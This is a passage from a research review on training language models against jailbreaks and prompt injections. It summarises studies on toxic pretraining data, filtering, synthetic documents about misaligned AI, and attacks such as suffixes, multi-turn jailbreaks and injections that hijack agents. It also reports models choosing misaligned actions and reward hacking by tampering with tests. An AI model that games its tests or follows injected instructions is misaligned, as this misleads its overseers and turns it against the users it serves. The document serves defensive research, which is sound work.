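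To test this on language, the researchers pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. These posts made up 0% to 25% of the total. The table compares the model trained without these posts to the one trained with 10%, which gave the best results overall. The scores measure how toxic the models' output is, from 0 to 100. Steering means shifting a model's internal states away from the toxic direction as it generates text.

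| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

The model with 4chan in its pretraining data was more toxic without treatment, but every treatment worked better on it. This exposure improved the results of supervised fine-tuning only slightly and those of preference training much more. Weak steering barely affected the exposed model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering harmed that ability in both models, especially the exposed one.

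The benefit for adversarial examples is much less certain. Li and colleagues attacked both models with optimised suffixes on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack success rate per request was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the exposed one. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be chance. The exposed model had also become worse at predicting text, which may have made its harmful answers less coherent.

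In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got good results from removing a different kind of text, to keep a model from learning specialist biology that someone might misuse. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training, so that harmless biology could stay in. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

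On multiple-choice questions about the unwanted knowledge, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and a filtered one 33.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a broad test of other subjects, they scored 45.7% and 44.7%. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, but they still performed worse on it than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

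Benign fine-tuning produced the same contrast. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject. It did quickly remove the protection from circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

O'Brien and colleagues explain the conflict by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents cannot easily work out the facts. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no rare information, so a model can learn to do either from many sources. Removing the worst examples leaves that ability in place and removes material that could teach the model to recognise the problem.

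They tested this idea on two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of them trained on filtered text. Filtering made the model only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and much more vulnerable to prompts that contain a few examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Both models were small, but the result fits the distinction.

Removal also fails when the attacker can supply the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. Circuit breaking prevented this, and using it with filtering worked better than using either alone. But an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages defeated all the defences.

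For adversarial training, the distinction means that a developer can use removal to limit what an attacker can get from a successful jailbreak, but should not expect it to make the model better at refusing. Resistance to prompt injection is also a propensity, since the attacker's instruction may be an everyday request, such as sending an email, that requires no special knowledge.

### Can a description teach the failure?

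A model trained on examples of bad behaviour may learn to behave that way. Documents that only discuss the behaviour can have the same effect, because the model may learn from them that AI systems usually act that way.

*Alignment Pretraining* tests this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. The researchers wrote questions in which an AI system chooses between two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intend. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. They then generated millions of synthetic news articles, stories, lectures and research papers in which AI systems faced similar choices. These documents made up about 1% of the pretraining text. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

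| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents showing misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents showing well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about misaligned AI made the model's choices slightly more misaligned, but not on the held-out questions. Documents about well-behaved AI improved its choices by a far larger amount, including on the held-out questions. Many of these documents describe a system that considers the harmful action and decides against it. Mentioning the failure therefore did not prevent a large improvement, as long as the text also showed the right decision.

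The filtered model's results complicate O'Brien and colleagues' explanation, because choosing a misaligned action is a propensity, yet removing text about AI made such choices less common. This may be because discussions of AI behaviour are a fairly distinct part of the web, whereas rudeness and compliance appear everywhere. If so, filtering might work for any behaviour that a model learns from a small, identifiable set of documents.

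The model pretrained with good examples still did better after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained throughout on documents about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model which has learned a bad behaviour clearly may be easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. But when they added such documents only towards the end of training, some of the harm survived the later stages.

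These figures come from a choice between two written options. They show what a small model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what a capable model does when it can use tools. The researchers could not afford to repeat each pretraining run, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

Researchers at Anthropic studied a narrower failure in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program. They trained models on synthetic documents that described Claude, Anthropic's assistant, as prone to reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it. The models then did more reward hacking. Further training of the kind that turns a model into an assistant removed the most blatant cases, but some subtler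 effects remained.

Synthetic documents can also backfire when they contain falsehoods. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filtering by adding deliberately wrong biology texts late in training, expecting the model to learn false facts that would hinder an attacker. Instead, the texts often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about the unwanted knowledge. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

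A developer who adds collected failures to pretraining data has good reason to include the correct response in the same document. Without it, an archive of successful jailbreaks, or a long report on how often a named assistant falls for them, would give the model only failures to imitate.

### A proof for a simplified model

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026), a theoretical paper, is the exception to the lack of attacks in pretraining. It analyses a linear transformer that faces newly calculated worst-case attacks throughout pretraining. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and the linear version is simple enough for mathematicians to analyse exactly.

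The model in the proof learns to sort points into two classes. For each task $t$, its input contains a set $\mathcal{D}_t$ of unaltered points with their labels, followed by a new point $x_t$ that it has to classify. The model picks up the task from the labelled points without changing its parameters, which is known as in-context learning. During pretraining, an attacker may shift the new point by $\Delta$:

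$$\min_{\Theta}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\max_{\|\Delta\|_2\le\epsilon\sqrt{d}}\;L\big(y_t\,f(x_t+\Delta;\,\Theta,\,\mathcal{D}_t)\big)$$

This is the min-max objective again, averaged over $T$ tasks. $\Theta$ is the model's parameters, $y_t$ is the correct label ($+1$ or $-1$), and the sign of $f$ is the model's prediction. Each point has $d$ coordinates, and $\epsilon$ sets how far the attacker may move it.

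Kumano proves that a model with enough layers, pretrained in this way on enough tasks, can approach the lowest error any classifier could achieve under such attacks. It does so on unseen tasks, without further adversarial training. Kumano also shows that, for a suitable choice of parameters, the gap to this lowest error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of labelled points in the input. A model with standard pretraining cannot in general reach the same robustness, even with unlimited data.

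The best rules with and without an attacker show why. Each class forms a cloud of points. Let $\mu$ be the centre of the positive class and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of the cloud. The best rule gives the coordinates these weights:

$$\underbrace{\Sigma^{-1}\mu}_{\text{no attacker}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu}_{\text{with an attacker}}$$

The number $\tau$ grows with the size of the permitted shift, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose one coordinate has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, while another has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 1 and 10, because the second coordinate is weak but very consistent. An attacker can cancel its signal with a shift of 0.1. With $\tau=1$, which corresponds to a permitted shift of about 0.5, the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1, so the model relies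 mainly on the coordinate that is harder to overturn. It also gives up useful information, so adversarial pretraining can reduce accuracy on unaltered points, as Kumano finds. The robust model also needs more labelled examples.

The result shows that robustness from pretraining can in principle carry over to new tasks. But all the tasks in the proof are rotated versions of the same pair of clouds, and the attacker has the same limit on $\Delta$ in pretraining and in testing. That limit must also be too small for the attacker to cancel the whole difference between the classes. A new jailbreak technique changes the attack, so the theorem does not show that pretraining on today's jailbreaks would protect a language model against different ones.

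### A stage that developers rarely repeat

Developers normally pretrain each model only once, so they could seldom use pretraining to address a newly found attack, even if it turned out to be the best stage for safety examples. Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, for a model far smaller than the leading ones.

A developer can avoid restarting pretraining by continuing it for a short time. *Alignment Pretraining* trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. After the usual fine-tuning and preference training, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen ten times as many such documents throughout pretraining. If the compute per token matched the full run's, the extra billion tokens would take about 36 processor-hours. The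 tests measured general behaviour in written scenarios, so it is still unknown whether the shortcut would work for jailbreaks.

Pretraining is better suited to material that stays useful for years, such as explanations of why a request is harmful and examples of good refusals. A particular jailbreak may be out of date before the next pretraining run begins, so it makes more sense to add it during fine-tuning or preference training, where the developer can replace it as attacks change.

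## Does training on known attacks protect against new ones?

Pretraining and fine-tuning data can contain only attacks that somebody has already found. How well the model resists new attacks depends on how many examples it needs to learn a defence, and on how much of the range of possible attacks those examples represent. Theorists have worked out how many examples are needed, but only for very simple problems.

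### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied points with $d$ coordinates that belong to one of two classes. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the point $x$ follows a normal distribution around a centre that depends on the label:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\;\sigma^2 I)$$

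The coordinates of the centre $\theta^*$ have a typical size of 1. The noise $\sigma$ can reach a fixed multiple of $d^{1/4}$, so when $d$ is large it can far exceed the signal in any single coordinate.

One labelled example is still enough for about 99% accuracy on ordinary points. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the classifier's weights. Each weight is unreliable, but the errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up all $d$ coordinates.

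An attacker who may shift every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ can defeat this classifier, because the attacker chooses every shift to do harm and the shifts therefore don't cancel. A rough calculation shows how much more data the learner needs. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The signal adds about $d$ to the score for the correct class, and while noise dominates the weights, the attacker can subtract about $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The signal wins if

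$$\frac{\epsilon\, d\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}<d\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n>\epsilon^2\sigma^2\approx\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, apart from constants, this many examples is enough when $\epsilon$ is at most 1/4, and that no learning method can do much better. The number of examples $n$ needed for robustness satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}\;\le\;c'$$

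for some constants $c$ and $c'$. Below the lower limit, every possible learning method does hardly better than a coin toss under attack. If the number of coordinates grows a hundredfold, robust learning needs roughly ten times as many examples, while ordinary learning still needs one. The lower limit applies even to an attacker who prepares one shift per class in advance and never sees the trained classifier.

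Experiments showed the same gap. Under attack, an adversarially trained network classified the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so the drop on new images was mainly a loss of robustness.

On handwritten digits, by contrast, robustness carried over well. Schmidt and colleagues explain this with another model of the data, in which every coordinate is either $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that only adds up weighted coordinates needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$, small shifts disappear and one example is enough for both. Rounding also works for digit images because they are almost black and white. How much extra data robustness requires therefore depends on the problem, and a developer who can build the right structure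 into a classifier may avoid needing most of it.

*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) considers this result alongside work on the geometry of data and concludes that robust models need many parameters as well as much data. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for language models, and no known equivalent of rounding would remove the disguise from a jailbreak. Like Kumano's proof, the theorem assumes a fixed limit on the attacker, which a new technique may exceed.

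### Poor coverage and weak search

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, cite the bound as one reason why adversarially trained language models still fail on simple rewordings. They compare the loss that developers want to minimise with the loss that training actually minimises:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]\qquad\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)$$

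The $n$ training pairs are a small sample of $\tilde q$, the distribution of all prompts and harmful answers that occur together in natural language. A model can fail because the search for $\delta$ missed the worst change near a training prompt, or because no training prompt resembles the attack. Shifting the embeddings, as Xhonneux and colleagues did, improves the search. But a request translated or put into the past tense may be far from every training prompt, in which case a better search around those prompts won't find it.

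Hu and colleagues propose Distributional Adversarial Training, which uses a diffusion language model to generate more varied prompts. Unlike most language models, which write from left to right, a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can take a given answer and write a prompt that might plausibly have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 candidate prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect. They then trained that model to refuse the 1,600 prompts while an attack shifted the embeddings.

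They also proved a bound on what this substitution can cost. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ be the loss under attack when the diffusion model supplies the prompts. Then

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here $M$ is a limit on the size of the loss, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the generated prompts differ from the natural ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde q}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

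For each harmful answer $y$, the total variation distance TV measures how much the distribution of natural prompts differs from the distribution of generated ones. It is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of prompts, so it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, which Hu and colleagues do not test. Both losses lie between $-M$ and $M$, so they can never differ by more than $2M$, and the theorem guarantees nothing tighter when $\varepsilon=1$. To guarantee a difference of at most $0.1M$, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.05 or less, which is demanding for something as varied as language. The loss also needs an artificial cap, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. The theorem describes an average over everything the diffusion model might write, whereas the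 training used 16 hand-picked prompts per behaviour.

### Testing the new method

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, a different collection from the one used in training. The five attacks were optimised suffixes, rewrites by another model, random typing changes, prompts from the diffusion model and repeated sampling of the plain request. The table shows the share of behaviours on which each attack broke Llama3-8B at least once. "Any attack" is the share on which at least one of the five succeeded. The last column gives the score on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. A higher score means the model helped more often.

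| Training | Optimised suffix | Rewrites | Typing changes | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Shifted embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Shifted internal states | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breaking | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| Text and embedding attacks mixed | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
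| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Distributional Adversarial Training | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The four earlier defences left between 77% and 94% of behaviours open to at least one attack, and the new method left 36%. On Qwen2.5-14B, two earlier defences left 75% and 93% open, and the new method left 18%.

Nearly all of this advantage comes from one attack, which broke the other defences. The same diffusion model wrote both that attack and the training prompts, so the attack was not held out, even though the behaviours were new. Against the other attacks, the mixed defence did about as well as the new method or slightly better. Translation and past-tense rewording motivated the work, but the test included neither.

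The two simplest defences in the table each protected against some new techniques but failed almost completely against another. Training on diffusion prompts alone roughly halved the success of optimised suffixes and rewrites, neither of which it had included, but typing changes still broke 88% of behaviours. Training with shifted embeddings alone stopped typing changes completely but left 88% of behaviours open to diffusion prompts. A developer could not have predicted from the data alone which technique each defence would miss.

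More prompts per behaviour helped. When Hu and colleagues raised the number from 1 to 16, diffusion prompts, the strongest attack, went from succeeding on 54% of behaviours to 22%, while the XSTest score stayed around 40%. The main results give 32% for the same attack with 16 prompts, so differences in the training settings can apparently change the outcome by ten points, but that is too little to explain the fall from 54%.

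The effectiveness of the prompts mattered even more than their number. The researchers compared training on the 16 most effective candidates for each behaviour with training on the 16 least effective, many of which did not work even on an undefended model. With the models matched for helpfulness, diffusion prompts failed on 78% of behaviours after training on the effective candidates and on 39% after training on the ineffective ones. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour raised the latter figure to 46%. This supports keeping only prompts confirmed to make a model fail, at least when the later attacks come from the same generator. Kaushik and colleagues found that the same practice hurt performance on ordinary questions, which this comparison did not test.

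As robustness rose, the XSTest score fell from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama3-8B and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama, training with shifted embeddings alone lowered the score by the same amount, so the varied prompts do not seem to have caused the loss there. They may have contributed on Qwen, where shifted embeddings alone lowered the score only to 54.4%. Circuit breaking kept its high score partly because its training data included XSTest.

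### When 7,132 attacks taught less than 4,282

Adding more prompts reduced failures in that experiment because the diffusion model kept producing different ones. The mean similarity between its prompts was 0.178, lower than for optimised suffixes or typing changes. An attacker model that has learned to repeat one successful trick can greatly enlarge a collection without making it more varied.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing programs for finding prompt injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning and rewards it when an injection hijacks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). The researchers ran both on the same 560 practice tasks and saved every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded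 on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested it against three attacks, one static and two adaptive, that neither program had used. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, and with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent.

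| Model and training | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows, but only the first shows a difference of more than two tasks. If the counts of 19 and 11 came from separate samples of 40 tasks each, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points. A gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time by chance if the two collections protected equally well.

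Both models faced the same 40 tasks, however, so it is better to compare them only on the tasks where one failed and the other did not. If the 19 include all of the 11, the split is 8 to 0, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance 0.8% of the time. If 3 of the 11 are not among the 19, the split is 11 to 3 and the probability is 5.7%. If the two sets do not overlap, it is about 20%. We cannot tell from the totals alone which case applies, and none of these calculations accounts for random variation between training runs.

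Across all four rows, there were 43 failures in 160 tests for PISmith's injections and 33 for RL-Hammer's, a difference that chance could easily produce. The Llama rows are also a poor test of the effect of size, because the two collections for that model were almost equal, at 1,783 and 1,671 injections. The result is weak evidence that the larger collection did harm. But PISmith's collection for Qwen had two-thirds more attacks, and there is no sign that the extra ones made the model safer overall.

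The two Qwen agents also differed in usefulness. With no attack present, the one trained on PISmith's injections completed 60.82% of user tasks and the other completed 54.64%. This could explain part of the gap in the first row, because a less useful agent can be harder to hijack, as with StruQ.

The 40 tasks were also atypical, because He et al. chose ones on which simpler attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. The percentages would probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

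### Measuring variety by technique

He and colleagues suspect that both programs kept finding the same few techniques. Both already rewarded variety, but they measured it by wording. According to the RL-Hammer paper, its attacker earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while keeping the same technique.

To look beneath the wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned the descriptions into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix $X$, and looked for a small set of recurring components:

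$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_1$$

The 32 components in the matrix $D$ form a dictionary of techniques, and $\Gamma$ records how much of each component goes into each description. The first term is small when the components reproduce the descriptions accurately. The second term makes each description use only a few components. For a new attack, the method selects the closest components, and another language model grades how fully they explain the attack. The grade becomes an explainability score $\mathrm{ES}$ between 0 and 1. A reworded copy of a known technique should score close to 1, and an unfamiliar technique close to 0.

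If a program keeps discovering useful techniques, its growing dictionary should keep getting better at explaining unseen attacks. For RL-Hammer, the score on a family of unseen injections levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B and 0.35 with Llama-3.1-8B. For PISmith, the score stopped rising or fell slightly after about the first fifth of the run. This fits the suspicion that the attacks lack variety, but nobody has checked the grades against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not claim that this is the only cause of the weaker defence.

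### Ten techniques and a thousand finds

An illustrative example shows how a large collection can miss most of what an attacker might use. Suppose that ten techniques work against a model. Red-teamers find one of them 99.1% of the time and each of the other nine 0.1% of the time, and every find is independent. If technique $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of finds, the expected number of techniques still missing after $n$ finds is

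$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)^n$$

After 1,000 finds, any particular rare technique has a probability of $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$ of still being missing. The expected number missing is nine times this, or about 3.3 of the ten techniques.

The probability that the next find uses a missing technique is far smaller, because missing techniques are rare by construction:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i\,(1-p_i)^n\;\approx\;9\times 0.001\times 0.37\;\approx\;0.33\%$$

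Suppose the developer trains on all 1,000 finds, and the model now resists every technique in them but no others. A test on new finds by the same red team would show an attack success rate of about 0.33% per attempt. That figure would be accurate, but the model would still be easy to break, because an attacker who knows one of the three or so missing techniques can use it every time, not just as often as the red team does.

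Collecting more attacks in the same way closes this coverage gap slowly. The red team would need to find about 4,500 attacks before the expected number of missing techniques fell below 0.1. If it found all ten techniques equally often, 44 attacks would be enough. Real techniques are harder to count and partly overlap, and training on one often gives some protection against another, so the example exaggerates how sharply covered techniques are separated from missing ones. It also assumes a fixed list of techniques, whereas attackers invent new ones.

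The example also shows a limit of the bound for Distributional Adversarial Training. The bound applies to an average over natural prompts, so a rare prompt that always succeeds as an attack hardly changes that average.

### Rewarding attacks that use a new technique

PIPETTE, the system He and colleagues built, changes what the attacker model earns. It still gets a reward when an injection works, plus a bonus for covering new ground:

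$$r_{\text{cov}}=s\,(1-\mathrm{ES})$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the injection hijacked the agent and 0 otherwise, so nonsense earns nothing, however original it is. The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a technique that was new at the last rebuild soon stops earning the bonus. Old entries stay in the dictionary so that the attacker gains nothing by returning to them.

With this bonus, the explainability score on unseen injections rose to about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then repeated the four training experiments with the new collection. The worst of the three unseen attacks hijacked the Qwen3-4B agent on 8 of the 40 tasks after reinforcement learning and on 1 after supervised fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 4 after reinforcement learning and 2 after supervised fine-tuning. All four counts were lower than with either of the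 other two collections.

PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen and 2,112 for Llama, so size and variety increased together. Cutting all the collections to the same size would help separate the two effects. Wallace and colleagues' results with human attackers are better evidence for the effect of variety, because their most varied data set was the most useful for training even though it was also the smallest.

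PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains, to stop it from abandoning the user's task whenever it sees something suspicious. Before each action, the agent learns to check whether the latest material contains an instruction, and whether the planned action serves something the user asked for. During training the developer knows exactly where the injection is, so the system can score each token $y_j$ the agent writes:

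$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^+,y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^-,y_{<j})}$$

$H'$ is everything the agent has read and done so far, including the injection. The hint $z^+$ is an instruction to ignore the injection, and $z^-$ is an instruction to obey it. A token that is more likely under $z^+$ than under $z^-$ earns a positive score, so the agent gets feedback on individual steps as well as on the final outcome. After the full training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of user tasks with no attack, compared with 61.86% before any training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same injections lowered it to 59.79%.

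He and colleagues then compared the complete system with other trained defences. The static column below averages five prepared attacks on 420 tasks. The other two columns show adaptive attacks on the 40 vulnerable tasks. In the adaptive attacks, an attacker model could revise its injection about 250 times per task. All figures are shares of tasks.

| Model | Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive tree search | Adaptive genetic search |
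|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13.48% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.81% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.43% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.71% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.52% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.48% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Only its original training | 47.29% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.24% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

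SecOPD trains a model to act on contaminated material as it would have acted on the clean version. It did about as well as PIPETTE on static attacks, but under genetic search it failed on 12 of the 40 tasks, while PIPETTE failed on 2. That difference is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of tasks, but the difference on Llama, where Meta-SecAlign failed on 5 tasks and PIPETTE on 1, could be due to chance. PIPETTE made the Qwen model somewhat less useful under attack. With PIPETTE, the model completed 90.0% of user tasks during genetic search, compared with 97.5% without a defense.

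These results are among the better evidence that training can protect against attacks outside the data, because the defended models' training data included no attacks from either search method. But the test was easier than a determined attacker would make it. The attacker model had only 4 billion parameters, and nobody adjusted its instructions to exploit PIPETTE. The practice tasks and the test tasks also share tools for email, calendars and banking, and some injections in both sets have similar goals.

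PIPETTE ran only one round of attack and training, so it could not find weaknesses that the training itself introduced. He et al. warn that another round might produce too few successful attacks to learn from, the problem that ended MART's training after four rounds.

In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, Help Net Security suggests that companies buying AI agents ask vendors how many distinct techniques their tests covered, how the agent fared against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still completed its tasks.

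### Single messages and whole conversations

Leading commercial models also resist some kinds of attack much better than others, although outsiders do not know what their training data contains. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems. They sent each model 2,006 single adversarial messages and ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the models, in which the attacker could respond to refusals and change approach.

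Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-message attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows some of the largest contrasts.

| Model | Single messages that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
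| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The results cannot show that developers trained on single messages and neglected conversations, although this may be true of some models. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so a gap may come from the requests as much as from the format. Amazon's Nova models did much better in conversations than on single messages, which would be unexpected if developers generally neglected conversations. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode halved its multi-turn rate, so how a company runs a model can matter as much as a large difference in training. Conley and Chang describe their design as "comparative rather than causal".

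Their breakdown by strategy gives a small clue. They sorted most of the multi-turn attacks into five families, such as role-play and gradual escalation. Averaged over all models, success rates for the families ranged only from 20.04% to 29.89%, but within each family the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Grok without reasoning was weak against all five. A model that lacked training on one technique should be weak against that technique and strong against the others, so Grok's pattern looks more like a general difficulty with persistent attackers. Models with low overall rates still varied from family to family, so weaknesses to particular strategies may explain their remaining failures.

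In an earlier Cisco study of open-weight models, the success rate of multi-turn attacks ranged from 25.86% against a Google model to 92.78% against one from Mistral. Computer Weekly reported in *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* that the researchers believed each laboratory's priorities strongly influenced the results, with models built mainly for capability proving more vulnerable. That is a plausible explanation for the ranking, but the laboratories differ in many other ways. Cisco also has a commercial interest in its conclusion from the newer study, quoted by SC Media, that protection has to come from outside the model. To find out whether a lack of multi-turn attacks in the training data causes the gap, researchers would have to train the same model with and without them, then test both versions on the same requests in each format.

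## How long does a new exploit stay open?

No collection of attacks is complete, so some attacks will work on the day a developer releases a model. The harm they do depends partly on how long each one keeps working after somebody finds it. Here, an exploit is a working attack that somebody has found, and it stays open until the developer blocks it.

### Two new exploits a month

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the delay matters. Suppose that people find $\lambda$ new exploits a month and that each stays open for $W$ months on average. The average number open at any time is then

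$$L=\lambda W$$

The average number of open exploits equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time each stays open. If two appear each month and each stays open for four months, eight are open on average. If each stays open for only a quarter of a month, the average is 0.5. This rule, known as Little's law, comes from the mathematics of queues. It holds even when some exploits stay open much longer than others, as long as the arrival rate and the average time open stay steady.

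Even with an average of 0.5 open exploits, attackers would often have one that works. If exploits appear independently and at random times, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment is $1-e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average number open. A developer who cuts the delay from four months to about a week lowers the average from eight to 0.5, which reduces this chance from 99.97% to 39%.

A few slow repairs can also account for most of the exploits open at a given time. Suppose that two new exploits appear each month, and that nine in ten close after a quarter of a month while the tenth stays open for 15 months. On average, about 3.5 exploits are then open, and three of them are slow cases. Making the fast repairs instantaneous would only lower the average to three.

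### Where the time goes

The delay starts when the first attacker finds the exploit, which may be long before the developer hears of it. It has six parts, although some can overlap:

$$W=t_{\text{detection}}+t_{\text{reporting}}+t_{\text{examples}}+t_{\text{training}}+t_{\text{testing}}+t_{\text{release}}$$

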